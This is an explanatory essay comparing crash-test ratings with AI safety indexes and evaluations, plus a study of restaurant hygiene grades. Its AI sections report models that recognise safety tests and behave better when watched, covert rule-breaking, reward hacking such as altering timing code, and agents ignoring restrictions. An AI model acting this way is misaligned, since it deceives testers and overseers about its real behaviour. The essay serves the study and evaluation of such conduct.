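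Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, deceived its regulators by altering test cars and paperwork. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, it admitted cutting a notch into the inner lining of the front doors for a side-impact test. The notch made the lining less likely to break into sharp edges near the occupant, and the cars on sale didn't have it. The next month, Daihatsu disclosed that in a pole test for two hybrid SUVs, where the rules required results for both sides of the car, it had submitted data from the left side as the result for the right.

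That December, an independent committee reported 174 irregularities involving 64 models, some sold under Toyota's name. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989. In some crash tests, a timer set off the air bags, but in the cars people bought, a sensor had to detect the crash first. The tests therefore gave no evidence that the air bags would go off in time. The committee blamed very tight development schedules and the pressure on staff to pass each test at the first attempt.

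Volkswagen cheated on a legal emissions limit, and Daihatsu cheated on the safety approvals it needed to sell its cars. Neither case involved a star rating. The temptation to cheat is probably greater with a minimum standard than with a rating, because a car that fails the standard cannot be sold.

Crash ratings are also harder to cheat in these ways. A car's steel structure can't detect a test and change how it performs, and NHTSA buys the cars it rates from dealers, so the manufacturer has no chance to notch the doors. The check marks for driver-assistance technology are easier to cheat. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) explains that a carmaker can earn one by attesting that its system passes the tests, though the notice gives no sign that any carmaker has made a false declaration. The systems also run on software, which could in principle recognise a test track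 as Volkswagen's software recognised the rollers, and an AI chatbot is entirely software.

### Saturation

A rating can also stop being useful because carmakers have honestly improved their cars. Once nearly every car has the top grade, buyers can't use it to choose and manufacturers have nothing left to gain from it. This is called saturation, and it happened with the institute's side test. According to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021), only about one model in five was rated Good when the test began in 2003, but almost all were by 2021.

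When the institute hit 20 small SUVs with its heavier, faster barrier in 2021, their grades spread out again:

| Grade | Original side test | Harder side test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 20 | 1 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 9 |
| Marginal | 0 | 8 |
| Poor | 0 | 2 |

All 20 SUVs in this group got the same grade in the original test. In the harder test, the two SUVs got different grades in 125 of the 190 possible pairs, or 66 percent.

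The extra energy was only part of the reason. The new barrier's face is designed to act more like the front of a real SUV or pickup, and it bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, so it can push the doors into the cabin even when the pillar holds. All 20 vehicles were rated Good for structure in the original test, but only eight were in the new one. On the Honda HR-V, the pillar began to tear away from the frame, and the side of the car crushed inwards almost to the centre of the driver's seat. Carmakers had spent 18 years improving their cars against a barrier that struck differently. The results can't show whether they had deliberately ignored other ways a car can be hit or had never been required to address them.

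Other kinds of vehicle did better. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that two midsize SUVs earned Acceptable ratings and six earned Marginal, while many of the rest earned Good. In 2022, IIHS tested 11 small cars and rated two Good, five Acceptable and four Poor.

Carmakers seem to have responded fairly quickly. WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* lists the HR-V, Hyundai Tucson and Kia Sportage as Top Safety Pick+ winners for 2026. The Tucson and Sportage were both rated Marginal in 2021. The award requires a Good rating in every crash test, so all three must have improved in the side test within five years. The Sportage's award covers only vehicles built after May 2025.

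The institute has also made the awards harder to win. In 2025 a car could be a Top Safety Pick with an Acceptable rating for protecting the back-seat passenger, but in 2026 it needs a Good rating. Even so, 63 models qualified when the 2026 list came out, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier. If the number keeps rising, the institute will have to raise the requirements again.

In 2024, when the vast majority of new vehicles had automatic emergency braking, IIHS (2024) introduced a test of the technology at higher speeds, with motorcycles and large trucks added as targets. Only one of the first ten small SUVs tested was rated Good.

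These changes can take a long time, even at an organisation that doesn't need a government's approval. The side ratings were already saturated in 2010, but the organisation didn't introduce the harder test until 2021. It then published both sets of ratings together and kept the original test as the requirement for its awards until 2023. This gave carmakers time to adapt, but a car could still win an award in 2022 with a poor result in the newer test.

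### Ratings that expire

Changing a test makes old and new ratings hard to compare. A car that earned five stars in 2020 may well be less safe than one that earned four in 2026, because the two went through different tests. Euro NCAP therefore lets each rating expire after at most six years, since the standards have changed even if the car hasn't. If a manufacturer gives a car a facelift or a significant update before then, Euro NCAP checks whether the rating still applies.

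Expiry only partly solves the problem. Euro NCAP now updates its criteria every three years, and a rating can last for six, so valid ratings from three different sets of rules can be in use at once. Euro NCAP says that comparing ratings from different years is meaningful only if the rules changed little in between, and it calls the 2026 revision the largest since the overall rating began in 2009.

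The US programme avoids this problem by keeping its star formula fixed, but carmakers have caught up with it. In the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, Daniel Greene calls the rating "a mere participation trophy" because nearly all manufacturers now earn four or five stars.

### The delayed American update

NHTSA last made a major upgrade to the programme for model year 2011. At the end of 2024, it announced check marks for four more driver-assistance technologies, stricter tests for automatic emergency braking, and a first assessment of how well cars protect the pedestrians they hit. These changes were due to start with model year 2026, but in September 2025 NHTSA postponed them to model year 2027.

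The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, had asked for at least another year. Its best argument was that NHTSA had not yet published the procedures for the pedestrian tests, so manufacturers could not know what to design for or whether they would have to repeat their own tests. The agency accepted this argument, and it also wanted time to try out the procedures on 2025 cars and build the databases it needed.

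But NHTSA rejected the idea that most cars should pass at the start. A rating isn't a legal minimum, so a new test that few cars pass can still be useful. The institute's results for small SUVs support this view, since 19 out of 20 fell short of a Good rating and the ratings then gave carmakers a target.

The alliance also objected to check marks. A car that barely passes gets the same mark as one that does far better, so the manufacturer has no reason to keep improving. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful, but replied that buyers can count how many technologies pass on each car, and that check marks had worked before:

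| Technology | Share of vehicles that met the requirements at first | In 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward collision warning | About 6% (2011) | 92% |
| Automatic braking before a crash | Under 5% (2017) | Over 80% |

These figures show that the technology spread while the check marks existed, but not how much the check marks contributed. Sensors also became cheaper, and IIHS was rating crash prevention over much of the same period. The table also supports the alliance's point about differences between cars, because a mark that 92 percent of vehicles earn does little to distinguish them.

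Check marks don't affect the stars either, so a car could fail all the new driver-assistance tests and keep its five stars. Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* notes that the overall star rating will still depend only on how well a car protects people in a crash.

By October 2026, some of the update was in place and more of it had slipped:

| Part of the programme | Position in 2026 |
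| --- | --- |
| Four new driver-assistance check marks | In force for model year 2027, with early credit for 2026 models that passed |
| Pedestrian protection | First results published on 18 September, as pass or fail |
| Rear automatic braking | Proposed on 28 May, with comments accepted until 26 August |
| Comparative rating for crash-avoidance technology | NHTSA proposes a one-year delay |
| New crash and overall ratings, and a new price sticker | NHTSA proposes a two-year delay |
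| Monitoring drivers for drowsiness | Expected from model year 2036 |

The early credit let a 2026 car pass before the delayed tests formally applied. Reuters' *Tesla Model Y first vehicle to pass new US driver-assistance tests* (2026) reports that the Model Y was the first to pass, in versions built from 12 November 2025. At the time, NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving system over concerns that it may fail to detect or warn drivers in poor visibility. The new tests cover pedestrian braking, lane keeping and blind spots, so passing them doesn't resolve those concerns.

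The pedestrian tests fire models of a child's head, an adult's head and parts of a leg at the front of the car. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 car models from ten manufacturers met the requirements. It doesn't give the number that failed, and the website has a category for models whose manufacturers did not submit results, so readers can't calculate a pass rate. If most of the models without results would fail, buyers will learn less from the new label than the count of passes suggests.

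The proposed roadmap, which runs to 2035, shows how far apart the American and European programmes have moved. PolicyRisk lists drowsiness monitoring for model year 2036, whereas Euro NCAP already gives points for monitoring occupants and keeping drivers engaged. The same proposal would end a voluntary set of tests that check whether side air bags could injure someone sitting too close. Carmakers had been submitting up to 30 test positions per vehicle. TÜV Rheinland reports NHTSA's view that the tests have achieved their goals, but PolicyRisk says the reason is that the procedures had not shown any correlation with injuries in real crashes and the results were hard to reproduce. Dropping such a test can improve a rating, because manufacturers stop spending money on a score that doesn't predict injuries.

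Carmakers want a faster programme as well as more notice. Three months after the delay they had asked for, the alliance's president, John Bozzella, complained that the programme does not test new technology fast or often enough. In *Vehicle safety is changing. NHTSA's NCAP should too*, Bozzella (2025) asks for regular updates on a set schedule. That is consistent with the earlier request, since carmakers that know test dates years ahead can plan redesigns around them. But the group has also continued to slow individual updates, by asking for 30 more days to comment on rear automatic braking (NHTSA, 2026).

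NHTSA may struggle to keep to any schedule. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency had 554 active employees in January, down from a peak of 790 in 2024. By 2022, it had finished six of the 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, and all six were late. Those rules are legal standards, but the same agency runs the ratings.

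The rating tests can also affect legal standards. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to give major manufacturers until September 2031, instead of September 2029, to meet the automatic braking requirement. Among its reasons, the agency cites preliminary NCAP tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary.

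## How AI developers and their models respond to being graded

Neither of the two indexes of AI companies shows steady improvement across editions. Their organisers changed the questions, the companies covered and the way they collected evidence, so a rise or fall in a score doesn't always mean that a company changed its behaviour.

### Transparency scores since 2023

| Edition | Developers scored | Average (out of 100) | Top score | Source of the evidence |
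| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information that the index team found |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that all 14 developers wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven developers, and the team's own research on six |

The first two editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 questions, yet the average score rose by 21 points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* attributes much of this rise to new information in companies' reports. On average, each company's report newly answered 16.6 questions. If each of those answers earned a point, the 2024 companies would have averaged about 41 from information that was already public, only four points more than the year before.

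Some of the new disclosures required very little of companies. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but didn't change how they worked. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, which outsiders could hardly have found out. But companies didn't always keep disclosing this information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of the three in 2025.

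The 2025 edition had harder questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek scored about 30 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so adding them explains roughly half of the 17-point drop.

The rest of the drop varied widely by company. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six. Harder questions alone can't explain such different losses. Mistral and Anthropic both wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, yet Anthropic lost only five points. Among the six companies graded in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

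### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, according to its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Its first grades, in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. In the scores below, an A is 4.0.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
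| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
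| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 (F) |
| Average of the first six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The biggest gain came in the first seven months, and much of it looks like a change in measurement. Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51. Its openness grade rose from a D+ to an A-, or about 2.4 points, which alone adds 0.4 to an average of six domains. Google DeepMind's openness grade rose from a D to a B, adding about 0.33, but its overall score rose by only 0.21, so its other five grades must have fallen on average.

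Between those two editions, FLI renamed the domain from "transparency and communication" to "information sharing" and cut the index from 42 indicators to 33. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gained two full letters or more in the same seven months, so the new questions probably raised their grades more than any increase in openness did.

The last two editions are easier to compare, because FLI kept all 35 indicators and added only two, on safety incidents and military use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed, while Meta gained 0.22 and xAI lost 0.52. DeepSeek never published a safety framework, yet its score nearly tripled during 2025 and then more than halved. Part of a swing like that probably comes from small changes to the review panel between editions.

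Participation in FLI's survey of companies hasn't grown lately. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's press release for the December 2025 edition, called the participation of five companies a "win for transparency" (Cumming, 2025). Five companies also answered in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out, but FLI was then grading nine companies instead of eight. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, which may be true, though he is not a neutral judge of it.

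Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. Critics of the Stanford index had made a similar complaint. That complaint doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, which depends on things like whistleblower protection that a company can offer whether or not its models are open.

### New policies and withdrawn promises

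In its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". It advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. By December, Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised a public version, which it had published by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta followed the advice only in part. Anthropic's publication is the clearest case of a company doing what the graders asked, though it might have published the policy anyway.

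The 2026 reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba on whistleblowing didn't match their policies. Meta was enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising it.

Testing got worse in at least one respect. Human uplift trials measure how much an AI model improves people's ability to do something dangerous. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credited Anthropic with the industry's only such trials on biological risks. A year later, FLI reported that no company had run one on the flagship models FLI graded. Anthropic got a C+ for risk assessment both times.

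The grades didn't stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their promises to pause if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors didn't, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what they do. OpenAI's revised framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently.

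Yet the grades for safety frameworks mostly didn't fall:

| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the same edition raised Anthropic's grade. The grade probably rose because the domain covers much more than the pledge to pause. Companies were publishing longer and more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached, and the reviewers gave them credit for this. Because FLI sets no minimum scores, a company can withdraw its most important promise and still improve its grade with better documentation.

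The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), which summarizes the July 2025 edition, already reported that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. Another year of public grades did not reverse this. Companies might have dropped the commitments sooner without the index, but nobody can test that.

### Training on the test

AI models learn from large collections of text, which may include a published benchmark's questions and the expected answers. A model that has seen them can score well without handling new requests any better. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to grade its models.

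A developer that prepares for a safety test by training its chatbot on thousands of varied requests for help with violence may make it safer for everyone, much as Hyundai's redesign of the Tucson protected people in both front seats. But if the training is too narrow, the chatbot learns to recognise the test's wording and little else. When researchers rewrote the prompts of an existing benchmark, scores fell slightly for most models and a lot for a few.

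Training on realistic failures seems to carry over better to real use. After a new model designed for long tasks misbehaved, OpenAI paused its staff's use of it and built tests from the incidents. The company reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in practice. This is its account of its own product, but it fits the evidence from crash tests, where a score is most useful if the test resembles real accidents.

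### Special versions on a leaderboard

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard ranks models by these votes, so it measures popularity, not safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still uses it to help decide which companies to grade.

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, which put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. But the version that earned the score was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. Meta mentioned this only in the small print. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. When the site ranked the public version, it came 32nd.

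*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study by Singh and colleagues published later that month, found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the result they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good, because each measured score includes some random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the chosen version would look about 20 points better than it is.

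A large benchmark leaves less room for this kind of luck. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 8 percent of requests, its score on 12,000 independent prompts has a standard error of

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 12,000) = 0.0025

or a quarter of a percentage point. The best of 27 equally safe versions would therefore look about half a point safer. The Llama 4 case is more worrying for safety ratings, because a company could submit a version that really does behave better and then sell a different one.

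Singh and colleagues also found that the leaderboard gave some companies more data to train on than others. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. In their experiments, training on such data improved performance on the kind of requests the site receives by as much as 112 percent. A tester that shares its prompts and results with some companies can therefore make its ranking unfair.

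### Models that recognise a test

In the cases so far, people at the company decided what to submit or what to train on. A model can also behave differently when tested, without anyone planning it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They often detect it by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which may include a comment that the situation looks artificial.

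In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for some of the improvement.

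Researchers at Anthropic got a similar result by changing a model's internal workings. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the internal patterns that had become stronger during safety training were associated with fake, suspicious or fictional content. When the researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, behaving more like the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing a pattern may disturb a model in other ways, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

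Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the test scenario was probably fictional. The findings come from the lab Neo Research, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, lists Kimi K2.6 among the other models that recognized they were being tested. This makes comparative ratings harder to trust, because if only one of two models recognizes the test, the difference in their scores may partly reflect that.

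Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. The best comparison with real use, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), examined how six models working as agents on long tasks decided what to do when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use.

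Hsu and Arnesen, who published the work on OpenAI's research blog, think the gap may depend on what a model believes the test is for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that thinks it is being graded on finishing the task may ignore a restriction that it would respect in real use. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it.

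A small experiment on one of Anthropic's models fits this explanation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave two versions of Claude Fable a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave:

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
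| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line told the model that its behaviour was being measured, which goes further than telling it that it was in a test. Only the newer model changed much. The result is tentative, since peralice spent a couple of days on it and tried the line in a single environment. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a separate task with exploitable flaws. A tester who saw only the 7 percent figure would think much better of the model than one who saw the 34 percent figure.

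Volkswagen's cars recognised the emissions test because engineers had written software to do so, and regulators could hold the company responsible. An AI model may instead learn to recognise tests as a by-product of ordinary training, and safety training may strengthen this tendency. Its developer may not know this, and may even believe that a good score reflects good behaviour.

### Cheating on the score

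A model can also exploit the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to write a fast program might alter the code that measures its speed, and a tester who doesn't notice would record a success.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The result depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR doesn't regard the figures as robust.

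To see why the choice matters, suppose a model tries 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35.

| Treatment of the 20 cheats | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as successes | 65 / 100 = 65% |
| Leave them out | 45 / 80 = 56% |
| Count them as failures | 45 / 100 = 45% |

The model's time horizon is longer than eight hours under the first two rules and shorter under the third. None of the rules is obviously right, because counting cheating as success rewards it, and counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the work honestly. For a safety grade, the cheating is itself a finding, and a tester should publish it separately.

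Gray Swan, an AI safety company, now measures reward hacking in many models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 scenarios, to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, cheated 4.1 percent of the time. On peralice's benchmark, they cheated in about 10 and 30 percent of runs, respectively. Both testers' results could be correct, because they used different scenarios. But a buyer who saw only one of the two figures for Opus 5.5 could be badly misled about how often it cheats. A very low figure is also ambiguous if the model may have recognised the scenarios.

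### Hidden prompts, ordinary accounts and live use

Keeping the test items secret is the obvious defence against training on the test. MLCommons does this with AILuminate, and because its public prompts come from the same pool as the secret ones, an honest system should do about equally well on both. With 1,200 prompts of each kind, a system that gave harmful answers to 4 percent of the public prompts and 6 percent of the hidden ones would show a gap of 2 points. The standard error of that gap is

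√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,200) = 0.009

or 0.9 points, so the gap would be a little more than twice the error. That is enough to raise suspicion but not to prove anything.

However, secret test prompts can leak, and secrecy does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise that a situation is artificial without having seen the exact question before.

To avoid being given a special version, a tester can use the product as an ordinary customer, just as NHTSA buys its cars from dealers. The Youth AI Safety Institute did this with its teenage accounts. Anyone can download and test an open model's files, which is essentially how people learned how the public version of Llama 4 performed. With a closed service, the company still controls every answer. It could in principle recognise a tester by payment details or an unusual stream of alarming questions, and it can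 change the product the day after the test.

Testing through ordinary accounts also removes some of the clues that reveal a test, because the model has its real instructions and tools. But a test account posing as a 13-year-old doesn't look like a real child's if it sends hundreds of messages about different crises in a week. Realism is even harder to achieve when testing agents. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that test environments need believable data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal the test to the model. As models get better at noticing small flaws, testers will have to spend more to hide them.

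The most direct check is to observe a product in live use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI says it monitors its models during training and internal use and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations with a new model, partly because a real conversation is less likely to look like a test.

Outside graders can rarely study real conversations with AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its models comes from private conversations, which companies usually can't share with academics or safety organisations. Companies' transparency scores are also among the lowest on how people use the models and with what effects. Live monitoring can also miss harm that leaves no trace in a conversation, such as when a teenager stops writing and gets hurt later. For now, outside graders have to rely on artificial tests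 that models increasingly recognise, or on figures from the companies they are grading.

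## Who runs the ratings, who pays for them and who acts on them

Some graders of AI get money as well as information from the companies they grade. Crash testers aren't entirely independent of the car industry either, but most of their money comes from elsewhere, and they can test a car whether or not its maker agrees.

### Who pays for crash tests

US taxpayers fund NHTSA's ratings. The agency chooses the models, mainly new or redesigned ones that sell in large numbers, and buys the cars from dealers. Its weak point is its exposure to political pressure. The Reagan administration stopped *The Car Book*, and the carmakers' trade group recently got new tests delayed by a year.

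Car insurers fund IIHS. They pay claims after crashes, so they gain when cars protect people better. IIHS picks and buys most of its test cars, although a carmaker can ask for a test outside the normal schedule and reimburse the institute for the car.

Euro NCAP's members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, which sponsor tests. Carmakers can also sponsor tests of their own models. To limit any advantage this gives them, Euro NCAP chooses the individual car, either from a dealer or, if the model isn't on sale yet, from the production line. The crash follows a published procedure, so a rival that suspects favouritism can buy the same model and repeat the test.

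Outsiders can't repeat a panel's judgement in that way, so a grader's independence matters more when the grade depends on judgement. The three main AI graders differ in where their money comes from and how they get hold of what they grade:

| | Youth AI Safety Institute | MLCommons | Future of Life Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Philanthropies, wealthy individuals and technology companies | Member organisations, including AI companies | Donations |
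| How it obtains what it grades | Opens ordinary user accounts | Runs open models, or sends its prompts to the company's service | Collects documents, survey answers and other testers' benchmark results |
| Main safeguard | A promise that funders have no say | Secret prompts and a secret judge | Outside reviewers chosen for having no conflicts of interest |

### Graders with industry money

The Youth AI Safety Institute started with a budget of $20 million a year. Duffy lists its backers as the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation, the Goldman Sachs banker Gene Sykes and other philanthropists. Common Sense Media told her that funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research.

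That promise bars funders from interfering with a rating, but they could still withdraw their money. If one backer gave $4 million a year, losing it would cut the institute's budget by a fifth, and the staff would know this when they rated that backer's product. Multi-year funding agreements would reduce the risk.

So far, the ratings don't suggest that OpenAI's funding has bought it leniency. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists earlier Common Sense Media ratings of High Risk for ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools, Unacceptable for Grok and Moderate for Claude. The institute then rated ChatGPT for Teens Unacceptable in October. Claude, which has the best rating on Hendrix's list, is made by Anthropic, another funder. Claude may well deserve that rating, but readers have to take a funder's good rating more on trust than a bad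 one.

Bruce Reed, who led the institute at its launch, told Hendrix that deciding what is acceptable for children is much harder than the technical work of testing for it. He thinks AI companies can't set those standards because the public doesn't trust them to and they aren't good at it. By his account, then, industry money could have the most influence on the most important part of the work. The institute also works with policymakers in Washington, the states and abroad, so it campaigns as well as tests.

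MLCommons is closer still to the industry. Its members include Google, whose models it has graded. Members bring technical knowledge, and companies are more likely to accept results from a test they helped to design. Keeping the prompts and the judge secret stops a company from training on the test, but members could still agree on a lenient scale. Carmakers also argue over the American star scale, but they do it in public. Unlike a private consortium, NHTSA has to answer their objections in print, as it did when it refused General Motors' proposal to weight the seats by how often people use them.

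### A campaigner as grader

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI received an F in the latest index.

In its index, FLI asks companies to endorse the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI organised, so a company can lose marks for not joining its grader's campaign. IIHS also lobbies for road-safety laws, but a carmaker's views on those laws don't affect its crash ratings.

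The direct effect on the grades is probably small. The statement is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, getting an A instead of an F on it would raise the overall score by 4.0 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07 points. But OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and reviewers who choose their own weights may count the statement for more than a tenth of the domain grade.

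The Future of Life Institute reports that it chose reviewers who had expertise and no conflicts of interest, and that it used the same search rules for every company. It keeps individual grades confidential, which protects reviewers from pressure but prevents readers from checking whether any reviewer is an outlier. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, signed the superintelligence statement, and another founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

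FLI's campaign for tighter rules benefits when companies look unsafe, so its incentive is the opposite of a company consortium's. Reviewers with strong opinions can still grade fairly, and readers can look up the evidence in FLI's published grading sheets. In its latest survey, FLI asked AI companies to disclose any financial, governance or commercial ties to the outside evaluators they use. It could publish the same details about its own reviewers and donors beside the grades.

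### What hygiene cards did in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades. From January 1998, inspectors issued a card after each visit, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants below 70 got a card showing only their score. Inspectors deducted 3 points for signs of cockroaches and 5 for food at the wrong temperature, so a kitchen with both could still display an A.

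Restaurants were already being inspected before the hygiene grade cards were introduced, so economists could see what happened when the public learned the results. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie matched inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with confidential sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants. A restaurant's revenue changed with its hygiene score only after the cards appeared. Where the law required restaurants to display the card, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for those with an A and by 0.7 percent for those with a B, and fell by 1 percent for those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in nearly $15,000 more.

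Average scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, but much of this came from a change in the marking rules before the cards were introduced. After allowing for that and a later, smaller change, Jin and Leslie attribute a rise of 4.4 points to compulsory display. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule. Restaurants in those cities received a card but didn't have to display it, and their scores rose by 3.25 points. The difference may understate the effect of making display compulsory, because owners could see that the rule was coming.

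Higher scores don't prove that kitchens got cleaner, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and concluded that the cards had cut them by 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

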